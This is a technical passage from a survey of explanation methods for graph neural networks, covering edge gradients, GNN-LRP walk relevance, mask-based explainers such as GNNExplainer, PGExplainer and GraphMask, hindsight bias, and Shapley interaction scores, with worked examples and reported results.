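The method, APEX, scores node features and nodes but not edges, which is its main limitation for questions about the graph. The same argument extends to gates, though Feng and colleagues don't try this. If every gate has the value $\alpha$, each aggregation raises the degree in $\alpha$ by at most 1 and each activation doubles it. The degree after $L$ blocks is therefore at most $2^{L+1}-2$, and $2^L-1$ points suffice, or 15 for four blocks. Feng and colleagues report that APEX identifies important nodes better than several other explainers, but they compare complete systems, so the result doesn't show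 how much exact integration contributes. Taking more steps can also reduce the integration error in an ordinary network, but it doesn't help with a poorly chosen baseline.

### A separate gate in every layer

So far each edge has had one gate for the whole network, but it can also have a separate gate $\omega^{(\ell)}$ in every layer. He and colleagues analyse this case by splitting the output of a linear GNN into walks. If a walk visits the nodes $j_0,j_1,\dots,j_L=v$, then

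$$z_v=\sum_{\text{walks}}\Bigg[\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\omega^{(\ell)}_{j_{\ell-1}j_\ell}\,\frac{\partial x^{(\ell)}_{j_\ell}}{\partial x^{(\ell-1)}_{j_{\ell-1}}}\Bigg]x^{(0)}_{j_0}$$

A walk crosses exactly one edge per layer, so each gate occurs at most once in each product. The output of a linear GNN is therefore a straight-line function of any one gate. Its slope equals its change as the gate goes from 0 to 1, so layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion are identical.

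The gradient can differ from occlusion and Integrated Gradients when the layers share a gate, even without any nonlinearity. The walk from "film" to "liked" and back contributes 1. If it has a single gate $\omega$ for both directions and both layers, its contribution becomes $\omega^2$. The gradient at $\omega=1$ is then 2, while occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give 1.

In a network with ReLU units, closing a gate can switch other units on or off. He and colleagues show that such a network still behaves linearly on average if every unit is active independently and with the same probability. There is no reason to expect trained networks to satisfy this assumption, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

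In one experiment, a four-layer network predicted how far each node in a random directed graph was from the nearest infected node. Layerwise gradients and occlusion gave very similar scores in all four layers. He and colleagues also report agreement for GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on eight real datasets. But some of these models had learned little. Accuracy on the three website networks ranged from 24% to 65%, and the two deepest GATs performed at chance on the sentiment data.

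Another test used a one-layer linear network that decided whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. Edge gradients recovered the right answer, including the sign. They were positive for neighbours of the predicted colour, negative for the other colour and almost zero for grey neighbours. Adding a third colour removed the negative gradients on edges to competing colours, because the network could collect evidence for each class separately. Using the margin as the output should make the gradients on these edges negative again, since the edges raise the logits of the competing classes.

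The sign of an edge's gradient can also change as the edge's weight falls. When He and colleagues lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recomputed its gradient, this time using one weight per edge for all layers, few edges changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. A positive gradient in graph classification therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing the edge. Many methods still rely on these simple scores. The single-edge score in EiG-Search, a recent explainer, is the same as occlusion, and gradients largely determine the masks that GNNExplainer learns.

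### Relevance along walks

A layerwise edge score still merges all the walks through that edge. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, keep them apart. Their method, GNN-LRP, passes relevance back as ordinary LRP does, but it follows one walk at a time and doesn't add up what arrives at a node from different walks. For a GCN, the rule is

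$$R_{jKL\ldots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\,R_{kL\ldots},\qquad \hat w=w+\gamma\max(0,w)$$

Capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the units inside them. $R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance propagated back along the walk to unit $k$ of node $K$, $h_j$ is the value of unit $j$ in node $J$, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the coefficient on the edge from $J$ to $K$. The parameter $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive connections, which makes the scores less noisy in deep networks. With $\gamma=0$, the rule is gradient times input, applied one layer at a time.

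The phrases "not good" and "not bad" show what this adds to word scores. Let an edge run from "not" to the adjective, and give each word one feature that marks it as "good" ($g$), "bad" ($b$) or "not" ($n$). Every node adds the features it receives to its own, and the network then computes

$$f=\sum_v\big[\,g_v-b_v-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_v-2b_v)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n_v-2g_v)\,\big]$$

Alone, "good" gets 1, "bad" gets −1 and "not" gets 0. Together with an adjective, "not" reverses the verdict.

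| | "not good" | "not bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −1 | 1 |
| Word score, adjective | 1 | −1 |
| Word score, "not" | −2 | 2 |
| Walk, adjective to itself | 1 | −1 |
| Walk, "not" to adjective | −2 | 2 |
| Walk, "not" to itself | 0 | 0 |

As in the two film reviews, a model with fixed word weights (here 1 for "good" and −2 for "not") would produce the same word scores for "not good". The walk scores rule out such a model, because "not" contributes nothing by itself and −2 through its link to "good".

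In a one-layer network, each walk is a single edge or self-connection, so layerwise edge scores would work equally well. With a second layer, walks separate contributions that an edge score combines. Suppose "good" passes its result on to "film", where the network makes its prediction. The edge from "good" to "film" has a single score of −1, which is the sum of 1 from the walk that started at "good" and −2 from the walk that started at "not".

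Schnake and colleagues found similar patterns in a two-layer GCN trained on sentences from film reviews. In one example, walks within "boring pictures" counted against the film and walks within "the best movies" counted in its favour. A model that used only separate words treated "like" as positive even though "didn't" came just before it.

Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding words to an empty graph in the order each method recommended and averaging the output along the way, so a higher value is better. On the review model, GNN-LRP reached 20.05, against 19.58 for LRP scores on single words and 15.27 for a random order. When they removed words while trying to preserve the output, where lower is better, the same three methods scored 20.12, 21.16 and 22.89. GNN-LRP beat the single-word scores by a modest margin in both tests. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP at adding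 words, with 20.23, although Schnake and colleagues call GNN-LRP the best method throughout.

### Adding up an exponential number of walks

The score of a subgraph $S$ is the sum of the scores of all walks that stay inside it. In "not good", the subgraph containing only "good" scores 1, the one containing only "not" scores 0, and the pair scores −1, so the walks that visit both words contribute −2. Adding word scores can't reveal this interaction, because the pair's score is then always the sum of its parts. The subgraph score isn't always what the model would output for $S$ alone, since the walk scores depend on which units are active in the full graph.

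The number of walks grows exponentially with depth. For the chain Nobody – liked – film – the, with a self-connection at every node, the counts are:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 10 | 26 | 68 | 466 | 3,194 | 57,314 |

The original GNN-LRP needs a separate pass for each walk. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues avoid this with the distributive law, $ab+ac=a(b+c)$. Many walks differ at one end and share the rest, so one can add up the parts that differ before multiplying by the part they share. If $T$ is the matrix of fractions in the GNN-LRP rule, the relevance at node $m$ in layer $l$ becomes

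$$r^{(l,m)}=\sum_{m'\in S}T^{(l,m,m')}\,r^{(l+1,m')}$$

One backward pass through the layers then gives the exact sum over all walks in $S$. For the ten-layer chain, this takes 10 products per layer, or 100 in all, instead of 57,314 walks. In general, the amount of computation falls from about $|S|^L$ to $L|S|^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of nodes in the subgraph.

Xiong and colleagues timed both versions on subgraphs of five nodes:

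| Dataset and network | Walk by walk | Single pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GIN with 3 layers | 0.22 s | 4.2 ms | 53 times |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN with 5 layers | 6.1 s | 6.4 ms | 940 times |
| BA-2Motifs, GIN with 7 layers | 142 s | 9.8 ms | 14,000 times |
| MUTAG, GIN with 3 layers | 4.2 s | 29 ms | 150 times |
| Graph-SST2, GCN with 3 layers | 316 s | 30 ms | 11,000 times |

They also propose counting walks that leave the subgraph, with each walk multiplied by $\alpha$ for every visit to an outside node. For "good" in "not good", the score becomes $1-2\alpha$, which changes sign at $\alpha=0.5$. With a small $\alpha$, the score reflects what the word contributes alone, and with a larger one it includes what happens to the word in context. In tests on molecules and film reviews, $\alpha=0$ wasn't always the best choice. The method beat the alternatives in six of eight comparisons,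 but only if each method used its best $\alpha$, which a user would not know in advance.

### Finding the most relevant walk

The single pass returns a sum, so it doesn't show which walk matters most. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong et al., 2023) searches for the highest-scoring walks by replacing the earlier method's sums with maxima. The search is exact for walks between individual units, but the fast version for walks between whole nodes, AMP-ave, is approximate.

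He and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps the full matrix products instead of averaging over the units in a node. On the infection task, where the correct explanation is the path from the nearest infected node, the replacement found 99.07% of the true paths and AMP-ave found 91.12%, in about the same time. They tested only nodes with a single correct path.

They call their search exact, but the printed algorithm doesn't guarantee this. At each node it keeps only one continuation towards the output, the one with the most relevance in total, and this can discard the best complete walk. For example, suppose two walks $p$ and $q$ arrive at a node and can continue in two ways:

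| | From $p$ | From $q$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Continuation 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The algorithm keeps continuation 1 and returns a walk that scores 0.8, although the best walk scores 0.9. The experiment is good evidence that the search works well on that task, but not that it always finds the top walk.

### When the same function gets different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP, unlike gradients, lacks implementation invariance because the chain rule does not hold for the ratios that LRP passes back.

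This problem arises in ordinary GNN layers. A layer can add up the neighbours' vectors and then multiply by the weight matrix, or multiply first and then add, with the same result. For example, if two neighbours have vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2) and the weights are (1, −1), their messages are 2 and −1 and the output is 1.

| Order of operations | Scores with $\gamma=0$ | Scores with $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
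| Add up, then multiply | 2 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Multiply, then add up | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

With $\gamma=1$, the second neighbour looks irrelevant in one version and harmful in the other, although both send the same information over the same edges. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a similar choice between merging batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer and treating it as a separate layer.

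Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) concede the objection in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. To address it, they rewrite the network in a standard form that computes the same function before they compute scores, mainly by merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear layers. This generally improved the explanations in their tests on image classification and visual question answering, though the size of the improvement depended on the quality measure. They didn't test GNNs, and merging batch normalisation doesn't determine whether to add or multiply first.

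Full invariance may also be the wrong standard for walks, because two networks can compute the same function while using an edge in different layers, and a walk score should reflect that. But this doesn't justify the differences in the table above, where the messages and the layers are identical. Anyone who reports GNN-LRP scores should therefore state $\gamma$ and the order of operations, and check whether the main walks keep their signs at $\gamma=0$. The choice of $\gamma$ is not standard. Schnake and colleagues used 3 for the film reviews, and 2 and 1 in the two layers of a network for synthetic graphs.

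## Learning which edges can be dropped

Occlusion and edge gradients score each edge with the others in place, so they don't show which edges can be dropped together without changing the model's prediction. Trying every combination is rarely possible, because a graph with 30 edges has over a billion subgraphs. Several explainers therefore learn an edge mask by gradient descent while keeping the model's weights fixed.

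### One mask for each prediction

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\ H(Y)-H(Y\mid G=G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained model, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain. To make this searchable, GNNExplainer gives every edge a value $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1 that scales the edge in all layers. In its usual form, it then minimises

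$$-\log P(y\mid \omega)+\alpha\sum_e\omega_e-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_e\big[\omega_e\log\omega_e+(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

where $y$ is the predicted class. The first term rewards a high probability for that class, and the second penalises large explanations. The third is an entropy penalty, which is highest at $\omega_e=0.5$ and pushes values towards 0 or 1. Ying and colleagues used a size weight $\alpha$ of 0.005 and learned a similar mask for the feature dimensions. GNNExplainer starts afresh for every prediction, takes 100 to 300 optimisation steps, and removes edges with low values at the end.

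Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on random graphs with small patterns attached, such as five-node "houses" and 3 × 3 grids. A node's class depended on its place in a pattern, and the pattern's edges counted as the correct explanation. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients and attention weights. This test assumes that the trained model relies on the whole pattern. They also set the explanation to the size of the true pattern, which a user would not know.

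The objective rewards confidence in the predicted class, even beyond the model's original confidence. Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 0 and −2, and the logit is their sum, so the predicted class has a probability of 73%. The best mask keeps only the first message, which raises the probability to 95%. The other two messages both get a score of 0, although one was irrelevant and the other counted against the prediction.

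The size penalty can also remove edges that support the prediction. If ten neighbours send equal messages and the logit is again their sum, the loss without the entropy term depends only on the total of the ten mask values:

| Each message | Logit with all edges | Best total of the mask values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.1 |

Explanations get smaller as the evidence gets stronger. Nothing in the loss determines which of the ten edges should stay. The entropy penalty pushes values above 0.5 up and values below 0.5 down, so the random starting values may determine which edges are kept.

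Fractional mask values cause another problem. Suppose two messages of 2 and −1 reach a node, and the network predicts a certain class only when their sum is close to 1. Mask values of 0.5 and 0 preserve the prediction with a smaller penalty than keeping both edges. But the resulting subgraph contains only the first edge, which at full strength gives a sum of 2 and therefore a different prediction. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* calls this kind of problem "introduced evidence" and notes that nearly binary masks reduce it.

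### A shared network that predicts the mask

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, replace the separate optimisations with one small network, PGExplainer, that predicts masks for all graphs. For graph classification, it reads the last-layer vectors at both ends of an edge and returns a number $a_{uv}$:

$$a_{uv}=\mathrm{MLP}\big([h_u^{(L)};\,h_v^{(L)}]\big),\qquad \omega_{uv}=\sigma\Big(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+a_{uv}}{\tau}\Big)$$

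Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the mask value is to 0 or 1. With $a_{uv}=0$ and $\epsilon=0.7$, for example, the mask value is 0.7 at $\tau=1$ and 0.9998 at $\tau=0.1$. A low temperature makes the mask behave almost like a random choice of edges while still allowing gradients to flow through it.

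PGExplainer's training minimises the cross-entropy between the original predictions and those on the masked graphs, summed over many graphs and several randomly drawn masks for each. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes an additional penalty on mask size. After training, PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further optimisation. Luo and colleagues report that its AUC, a measure of ranking quality, is up to 24.7% higher than that of the leading earlier method on graph classification.

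For node classification, the mask predictor also takes as input the last-layer vector of the node being classified, since an edge can matter for one node and not for another. The model computes its answer from this vector, so the mask predictor may be able to infer the answer and select edges to fit it. PGExplainer also learns a single mask for the input graph, as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out, so it can't show in which layer the model uses an edge.

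### A gate on every message

Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed their method, GraphMask, for text models with syntactic or entity graphs. It computes a separate gate for every edge in every layer:

$$\omega_{u\to v}^{(k)}=g^{(k)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)},h_v^{(k-1)},m_{u\to v}^{(k)}\big),\qquad \tilde m_{u\to v}^{(k)}=\omega_{u\to v}^{(k)}\,m_{u\to v}^{(k)}+\big(1-\omega_{u\to v}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)}$$

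The gate function $g$ is a small neural network, and $b$ is a learned baseline that replaces dropped messages. GraphMask first runs the original model and computes all the gates from its vectors and messages, then runs the model again with the gated messages. Unlike the mask predictor in PGExplainer, the gate function has no access to later layers or to the final answer.

The learned baseline keeps the model stable when messages are missing, but it also changes what GraphMask measures. For example, a network might count a node's neighbours by adding up a message of 1 from each. With a baseline of 1, GraphMask can drop every edge without changing the output, even though the output depends only on the edges. A test of whether a model uses its graph at all should therefore also include running GraphMask with the baseline fixed at zero.

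A gate must be able to close completely, because even a small nonzero value can let information through. An ordinary sigmoid never reaches 0, so GraphMask uses the Hard Concrete distribution, which stretches a sigmoid's range slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then cuts off the excess:

$$s=\sigma\Big(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\gamma}{\tau}\Big),\qquad \omega=\min\big(1,\max(0,\ s(r-l)+l)\big)$$

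The gate function supplies $\gamma$, while $l$ lies just below 0 and $r$ just above 1. (The appendix to the paper prints $l$ and $r$ the other way round, which would close the gates that should open.) It follows that a gate is nonzero with probability

$$P(\omega\neq0)=\sigma\big(\gamma-\tau\log(-l/r)\big)$$

With $l=-0.1$, $r=1.1$ and the temperature of 1/3 that Schlichtkrull and colleagues used, the probability that a gate is nonzero is 94% at $\gamma=2$, 69% at $\gamma=0$ and 10% at $\gamma=-3$. The number of open gates changes in whole steps, but its expected value changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so gradient descent can reduce the expected value. The probability that a gate is nonzero also serves as the edge's score. In the experiments, most of these scores ended up close to 0 or 1.

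GraphMask keeps as few messages as possible while limiting how far the output may change:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \min_{g,\,b}\ \sum_{\text{graphs}}\Big(\sum_{k}\sum_{(u,v)}P\big(\omega_{u\to v}^{(k)}\neq0\big)+\lambda\,\big(D-\beta\big)\Big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the original and the masked output, and $\beta$ is the tolerance, here 0.03. While the difference exceeds the tolerance, $\lambda$ grows and training puts more weight on preserving the output. Once the difference is small enough, $\lambda$ shrinks and more gates close. The user chooses an acceptable change in output, whereas GNNExplainer requires a penalty per edge. The tolerance applies to the dataset as a whole, so before interpreting a mask, one should check that it preserves the prediction being explained.

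### Hindsight bias

Training one gate function on many graphs is called amortisation. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used their colour-counting task to show why it matters. They trained a one-layer network to compare the number of edges of two colours in star graphs with 6 to 12 edges. The network is right every time, so it must count the edges of both colours, and those edges are the correct explanation.

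| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained over the dataset | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Suppose a network must decide whether a graph with four black, two blue and three red edges has more black edges than blue. The network counts the six black and blue edges, but a mask could keep just one black edge and get the same answer, because one is more than none. If black edges did not outnumber blue ones, a mask could drop every edge and the answer would still be right. Fitting a mask to one graph uses the answer already given for that graph, so it finds a smaller set of edges that leads to the same answer, even though the model didn't reach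 its answer that way. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

Better optimisation would not help. Erasure search looks directly for the largest set of edges it can remove without changing the prediction, and it did as badly as GNNExplainer. Requiring the prediction to change when the chosen edges are removed is not enough either. *MPGE* (2026) describes a method called CF² that combines this requirement with sufficiency. In the example, two black edges meet both conditions, because alone they make black more common, and without them the colours are tied at two each. The explanation would still omit the other two black edges and both blue ones.

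Amortisation works because the gate function must keep or drop each edge without access to the others. In this task, all black edges in a graph have identical inputs to the gate function, so it has to treat them alike. This makes the task ideal for amortisation, and a score of 99.4 is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on graphs with more varied nodes. The reported result understates Integrated Gradients, because its scores vary with the number of edges and Schlichtkrull and colleagues had to use the same cut-off for every graph. Its ranking of edges within a single graph may have been nearly perfect.

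### Entity graphs in question answering

Schlichtkrull and colleagues applied GraphMask to the question-answering network of De Cao and colleagues. They tested it on WikiHop, a set of questions whose answers require combining several documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%. Five training runs with different random seeds kept fairly similar sets of messages, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

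No one knows the correct explanation for a network like this, but dropping all the edges in one layer gives a rough check on where edges matter. The table compares the result for each layer with the share of the total score that each method assigned to that layer.

| Layer | Share in GNNExplainer | Share in Integrated Gradients | Share in GraphMask | Accuracy without the layer's edges | Loss of accuracy, in points |
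|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.3% | 11.3% | 51.6% | 33.1% | 26 |
| Second | 11.9% | 33.0% | 28.8% | 41.6% | 17 |
| Third | 83.8% | 55.7% | 19.6% | 52.0% | 7 |

Only GraphMask ranks the layers in the same order as the check. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues fitted GraphMask to each example separately, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the last layer and 0.4% in the first. They found the same hindsight bias in GNNExplainer's masks as in the colour task. Keeping only certain last-layer edges, mostly those leading into the predicted answer, was usually enough to reproduce the prediction.

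Integrated Gradients gives higher scores to edges in the last layer for a different reason. In a linear network, it splits each walk's contribution to the output equally among the gated edges the walk crosses. If a walk contributes 3 and crosses three gated edges, each edge scores 1, but if it crosses only one, in the last layer, that edge scores the full 3. Evidence from distant nodes is therefore spread over several edges.

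The check is imperfect because part of the 26-point loss from dropping the first layer's edges may come from giving the upper layers unusual input. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped all the messages GraphMask had kept, in all three layers, accuracy was still 45.2%, higher than the 33.1% after dropping only the first layer's edges. The likely reason is that learned baselines replaced the missing messages only in the three-layer test.

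De Cao and colleagues had found in an ablation that coreference edges helped only marginally, but GraphMask kept many of them in the first layer. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it kept joined mentions that were also linked by matching wording, compared with 32.4% of coreference edges in the whole dataset. The network seems to use coreference mainly where matching wording doesn't provide a link. This is compatible with the ablation, because such cases may be rare, or a network without coreference edges may learn to compensate.

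GraphMask kept complement edges, which join otherwise unconnected mentions, only in the first layer, but they made up 31.9% of all the edges it kept. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that the network uses them to gather context at the start. In 52% of the paths GraphMask kept, a complement edge came first, followed by two edges for matching wording or a shared document.

The kept paths connected the predicted answer to a mention of the question's entity in 72.1% of cases, and the average candidate in 69.2%. The network evidently sends information to the wrong candidates about as often as to the one it predicts, perhaps to compare them. The results therefore don't support reading the kept paths as chains of reasoning from the question to the answer.

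### Syntactic graphs in semantic role labelling

Semantic role labelling means identifying who did what to whom. In "Nobody liked the film", the predicate is "liked", "Nobody" fills the role of the one who likes, and "the film" fills the role of what is liked. Schlichtkrull and colleagues analysed two versions of a system by Marcheggiani and Titov (2017) that uses the sentence's dependency tree. One version has a single graph layer on top of an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word, and the other has two graph layers and no LSTM.

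GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in the version with the LSTM and 16% in the version without it, and both versions lost less than one point of F1. The subject and object links mattered most for verbs, and the links to modifiers mattered most for nouns. Several common relations, including punctuation, coordination and parts of names, were unnecessary.

The results also show how an encoder can supply information that a model would otherwise get from the graph. When two edges separated a noun from one of its arguments, GraphMask kept at least one of them in 70% of cases without the LSTM but in only 11% with it. For verbs, the figures were 93% without the LSTM and 90% with it. The two versions also differ in their number of graph layers, so the LSTM may not be the only reason for the gap in nouns.

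To check that the kept messages matter, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped more and more of them at random:

| Kept messages that remain | Question answering, accuracy | Roles with LSTM, F1 | Roles without LSTM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| All | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

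Removing a quarter of the messages that GraphMask kept lowers performance on role labelling steeply, by 3.5 and 8.7 points. Removing the other 96% and 84% of messages had lowered it by less than one point. This is good evidence that GraphMask separated useful messages from dispensable ones, as long as the baseline replaces whatever is missing.

### The model's own gates

The role-labelling network already scales each message by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested whether these gates could serve as importance scores, which would take much less computation than training GraphMask. They dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average of 0.16. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1 points.

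A low gate doesn't imply a small contribution, because the message it scales may be large. A gate of 0.05 on a message of length 40 lets through a vector of length 2, more than a gate of 0.3 on a message of length 2. In this network, the gates seem to adjust the scale of messages and not to filter out the useless ones. (The comparison with GraphMask may exaggerate the problem if nothing replaced the low-gate messages.)

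Attention weights in a GAT have a similar weakness, since they also multiply vectors of different sizes. Ying and colleagues add that an edge's attention weight is the same whichever node's prediction we want to explain. An edge with a high weight can still be irrelevant to a particular node's prediction, for instance because no walk through it reaches that node.

### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

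These methods date from 2019 and 2020, and later work by He and colleagues clarifies what GNNExplainer computes. They prove that the best mask value for an edge is 1 if the edge's gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is always negative over that range. The proof is for two classes and leaves out the size and entropy penalties. In these cases, GNNExplainer amounts to checking the sign of each edge's gradient, which takes a single backward pass for all edges.

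He and colleagues compared GNNExplainer's masks with a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.998 on the task of deciding whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and 0.85 for the four-layer network that measures distance from an infected node.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If half the edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the rule. In the infection test, GNNExplainer also took only 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.003. A standard optimiser such as Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so a mask value that starts at 0.5 can hardly rise above 0.57. The proof doesn't apply to graph classification, where most gradients change sign as the weight changes, although He and colleagues still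 found the masks to be similar.

The result explains why GNNExplainer doesn't distinguish harmful edges from irrelevant ones. To separate them when there are two classes, one can run GNNExplainer again for the class that the model rejected, which highlights the evidence against the prediction. On the red-and-blue task, subtracting the second mask from the first gave scores with a similarity of 0.974 to the plain edge gradients, so it is simpler to compute the gradients directly.

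The size penalty probably explains why the gradient result differs from that of the colour-counting task, where GNNExplainer kept only a fraction of the edges the network had counted. He and colleagues lowered the penalty to 0.001 in the red-and-blue test, and in the example with ten equal messages, all the edges remain as long as the prediction isn't too confident. Once a few edges are enough for near certainty, the gradients become tiny and the penalty removes the rest.

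Di Mauro and colleagues found in 2026 that repeated runs of GNNExplainer disagree. Equal edges and random starting values may also be part of the reason. If several sets of edges are almost equally good, a single run returns one of them without any sign that others exist.

### Recent mask-based explainers

The older methods are still in use. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) includes GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask among its graph-specific explainers. Some successors take amortisation further. TAGE (2022), as described in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, uses self-supervision to train one explainer for several downstream tasks without labels for those tasks.

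*MPGE*, an explainer for molecular classification, addresses the gap between soft masks and actual subgraphs. It learns a ranking of the edges by gradient descent but evaluates the explanation on the final subgraph, in which every edge is either present or absent. This avoids crediting a subgraph with a result that only fractional edges could produce. To find deletions that change the prediction, it tests sets of edges taken from the top of the ranking. Because the search follows this single order, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set. Hindsight bias also remains, since a subgraph with no fractional edges can still be sufficient without containing everything the model used.

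### Fitting a mask to one example or to a dataset

A mask fitted to one example shows which edges would have been enough for that prediction, so an edge's absence from the mask is not evidence that the model ignored it. Such a mask can be useful, for instance to a chemist looking for a small fragment that the model already classifies as toxic. Fitting a mask to one example is also the only option for an unusual graph with no comparable ones to train on. One should run the optimisation several times, turn each mask into a subgraph, and check that the model still makes the same prediction on it.

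For questions about the model's general behaviour, such as whether it uses coreference or in which layer syntax matters, the mask should come from a function trained on many graphs. The function should take as input only what the model has computed up to the layer being masked. Ideally, it is trained on some graphs and used to explain others. If it keeps far fewer edges on its training graphs than on new ones, or preserves the model's output much better on the training graphs, it has probably memorised individual examples, and hindsight bias can return.

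A dataset-level mask can make the opposite error and keep edges that a particular prediction doesn't need. In a graph with eight black edges and one blue edge, it would keep all nine, although black would still be more common if any six black edges were removed. If the dataset-level mask keeps an edge and the example-level mask for the same graph drops it, the model probably uses that kind of edge in general but has other evidence for this answer.

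## Scoring subgraphs and combinations of nodes or edges

A mask shows which edges are enough for a prediction, but not whether those edges contribute separately or only in combination. Single-edge scores don't show this either. For example, a nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Suppose a GIN adds up a message of 1 from each oxygen to get $s$, and its logit for "mutagenic" is $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. The logit is 1 with both bonds and 0 with one or none. Occlusion, which removes one bond at a time, gives each bond a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the output. If we keep one bond at a time instead, both score 0.

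### Shapley values and interactions

To compute a Shapley value, we add the bonds one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each bond causes. In the nitro example, the bond added second always causes the whole change. Each bond is added second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. The table compares this network with two others that give the same output when both bonds are present.

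| Logit | Neither | Either one | Both | Occlusion | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| $s/2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| $\min(s,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

The interaction is the output with both bonds, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It is positive when both bonds are needed and negative when either one is enough. The Shapley values and edge Integrated Gradients scores are the same in all three rows, so only the interaction distinguishes the three networks.

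In general there are $n$ players, which can be edges or nodes, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the players in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all players. The values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The Möbius interaction extends the last column of the table to groups of any size:

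$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The term $m(S)$ is the part of the output that the whole group $S$ produces and no smaller group inside it does. The Shapley value divides each $m(S)$ equally among the members of $S$.

Since $n$ nodes or edges form $2^n$ groups, most explanations score only single elements and pairs, and the credit for larger groups has to be assigned to these. If the output is 1 when three edges are all present and 0 otherwise, only the triple has a nonzero Möbius interaction. The Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over the possible sets of other edges, gives each of the three pairs 0.5. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3, so that the scores add up to the output. A nonzero pair score therefore doesn't prove that the pair has an effect without a third edge.

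### Searching for one connected subgraph

Computing Shapley values exactly for 20 players takes over a million model runs, so the methods for graphs either approximate the values or restrict the groups. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for a single connected subgraph with a high Shapley value. Each search starts with the whole graph and removes one node at a time, along with its edges, until the subgraph is small enough. If a removal splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps the largest piece. It runs the search 20 times.

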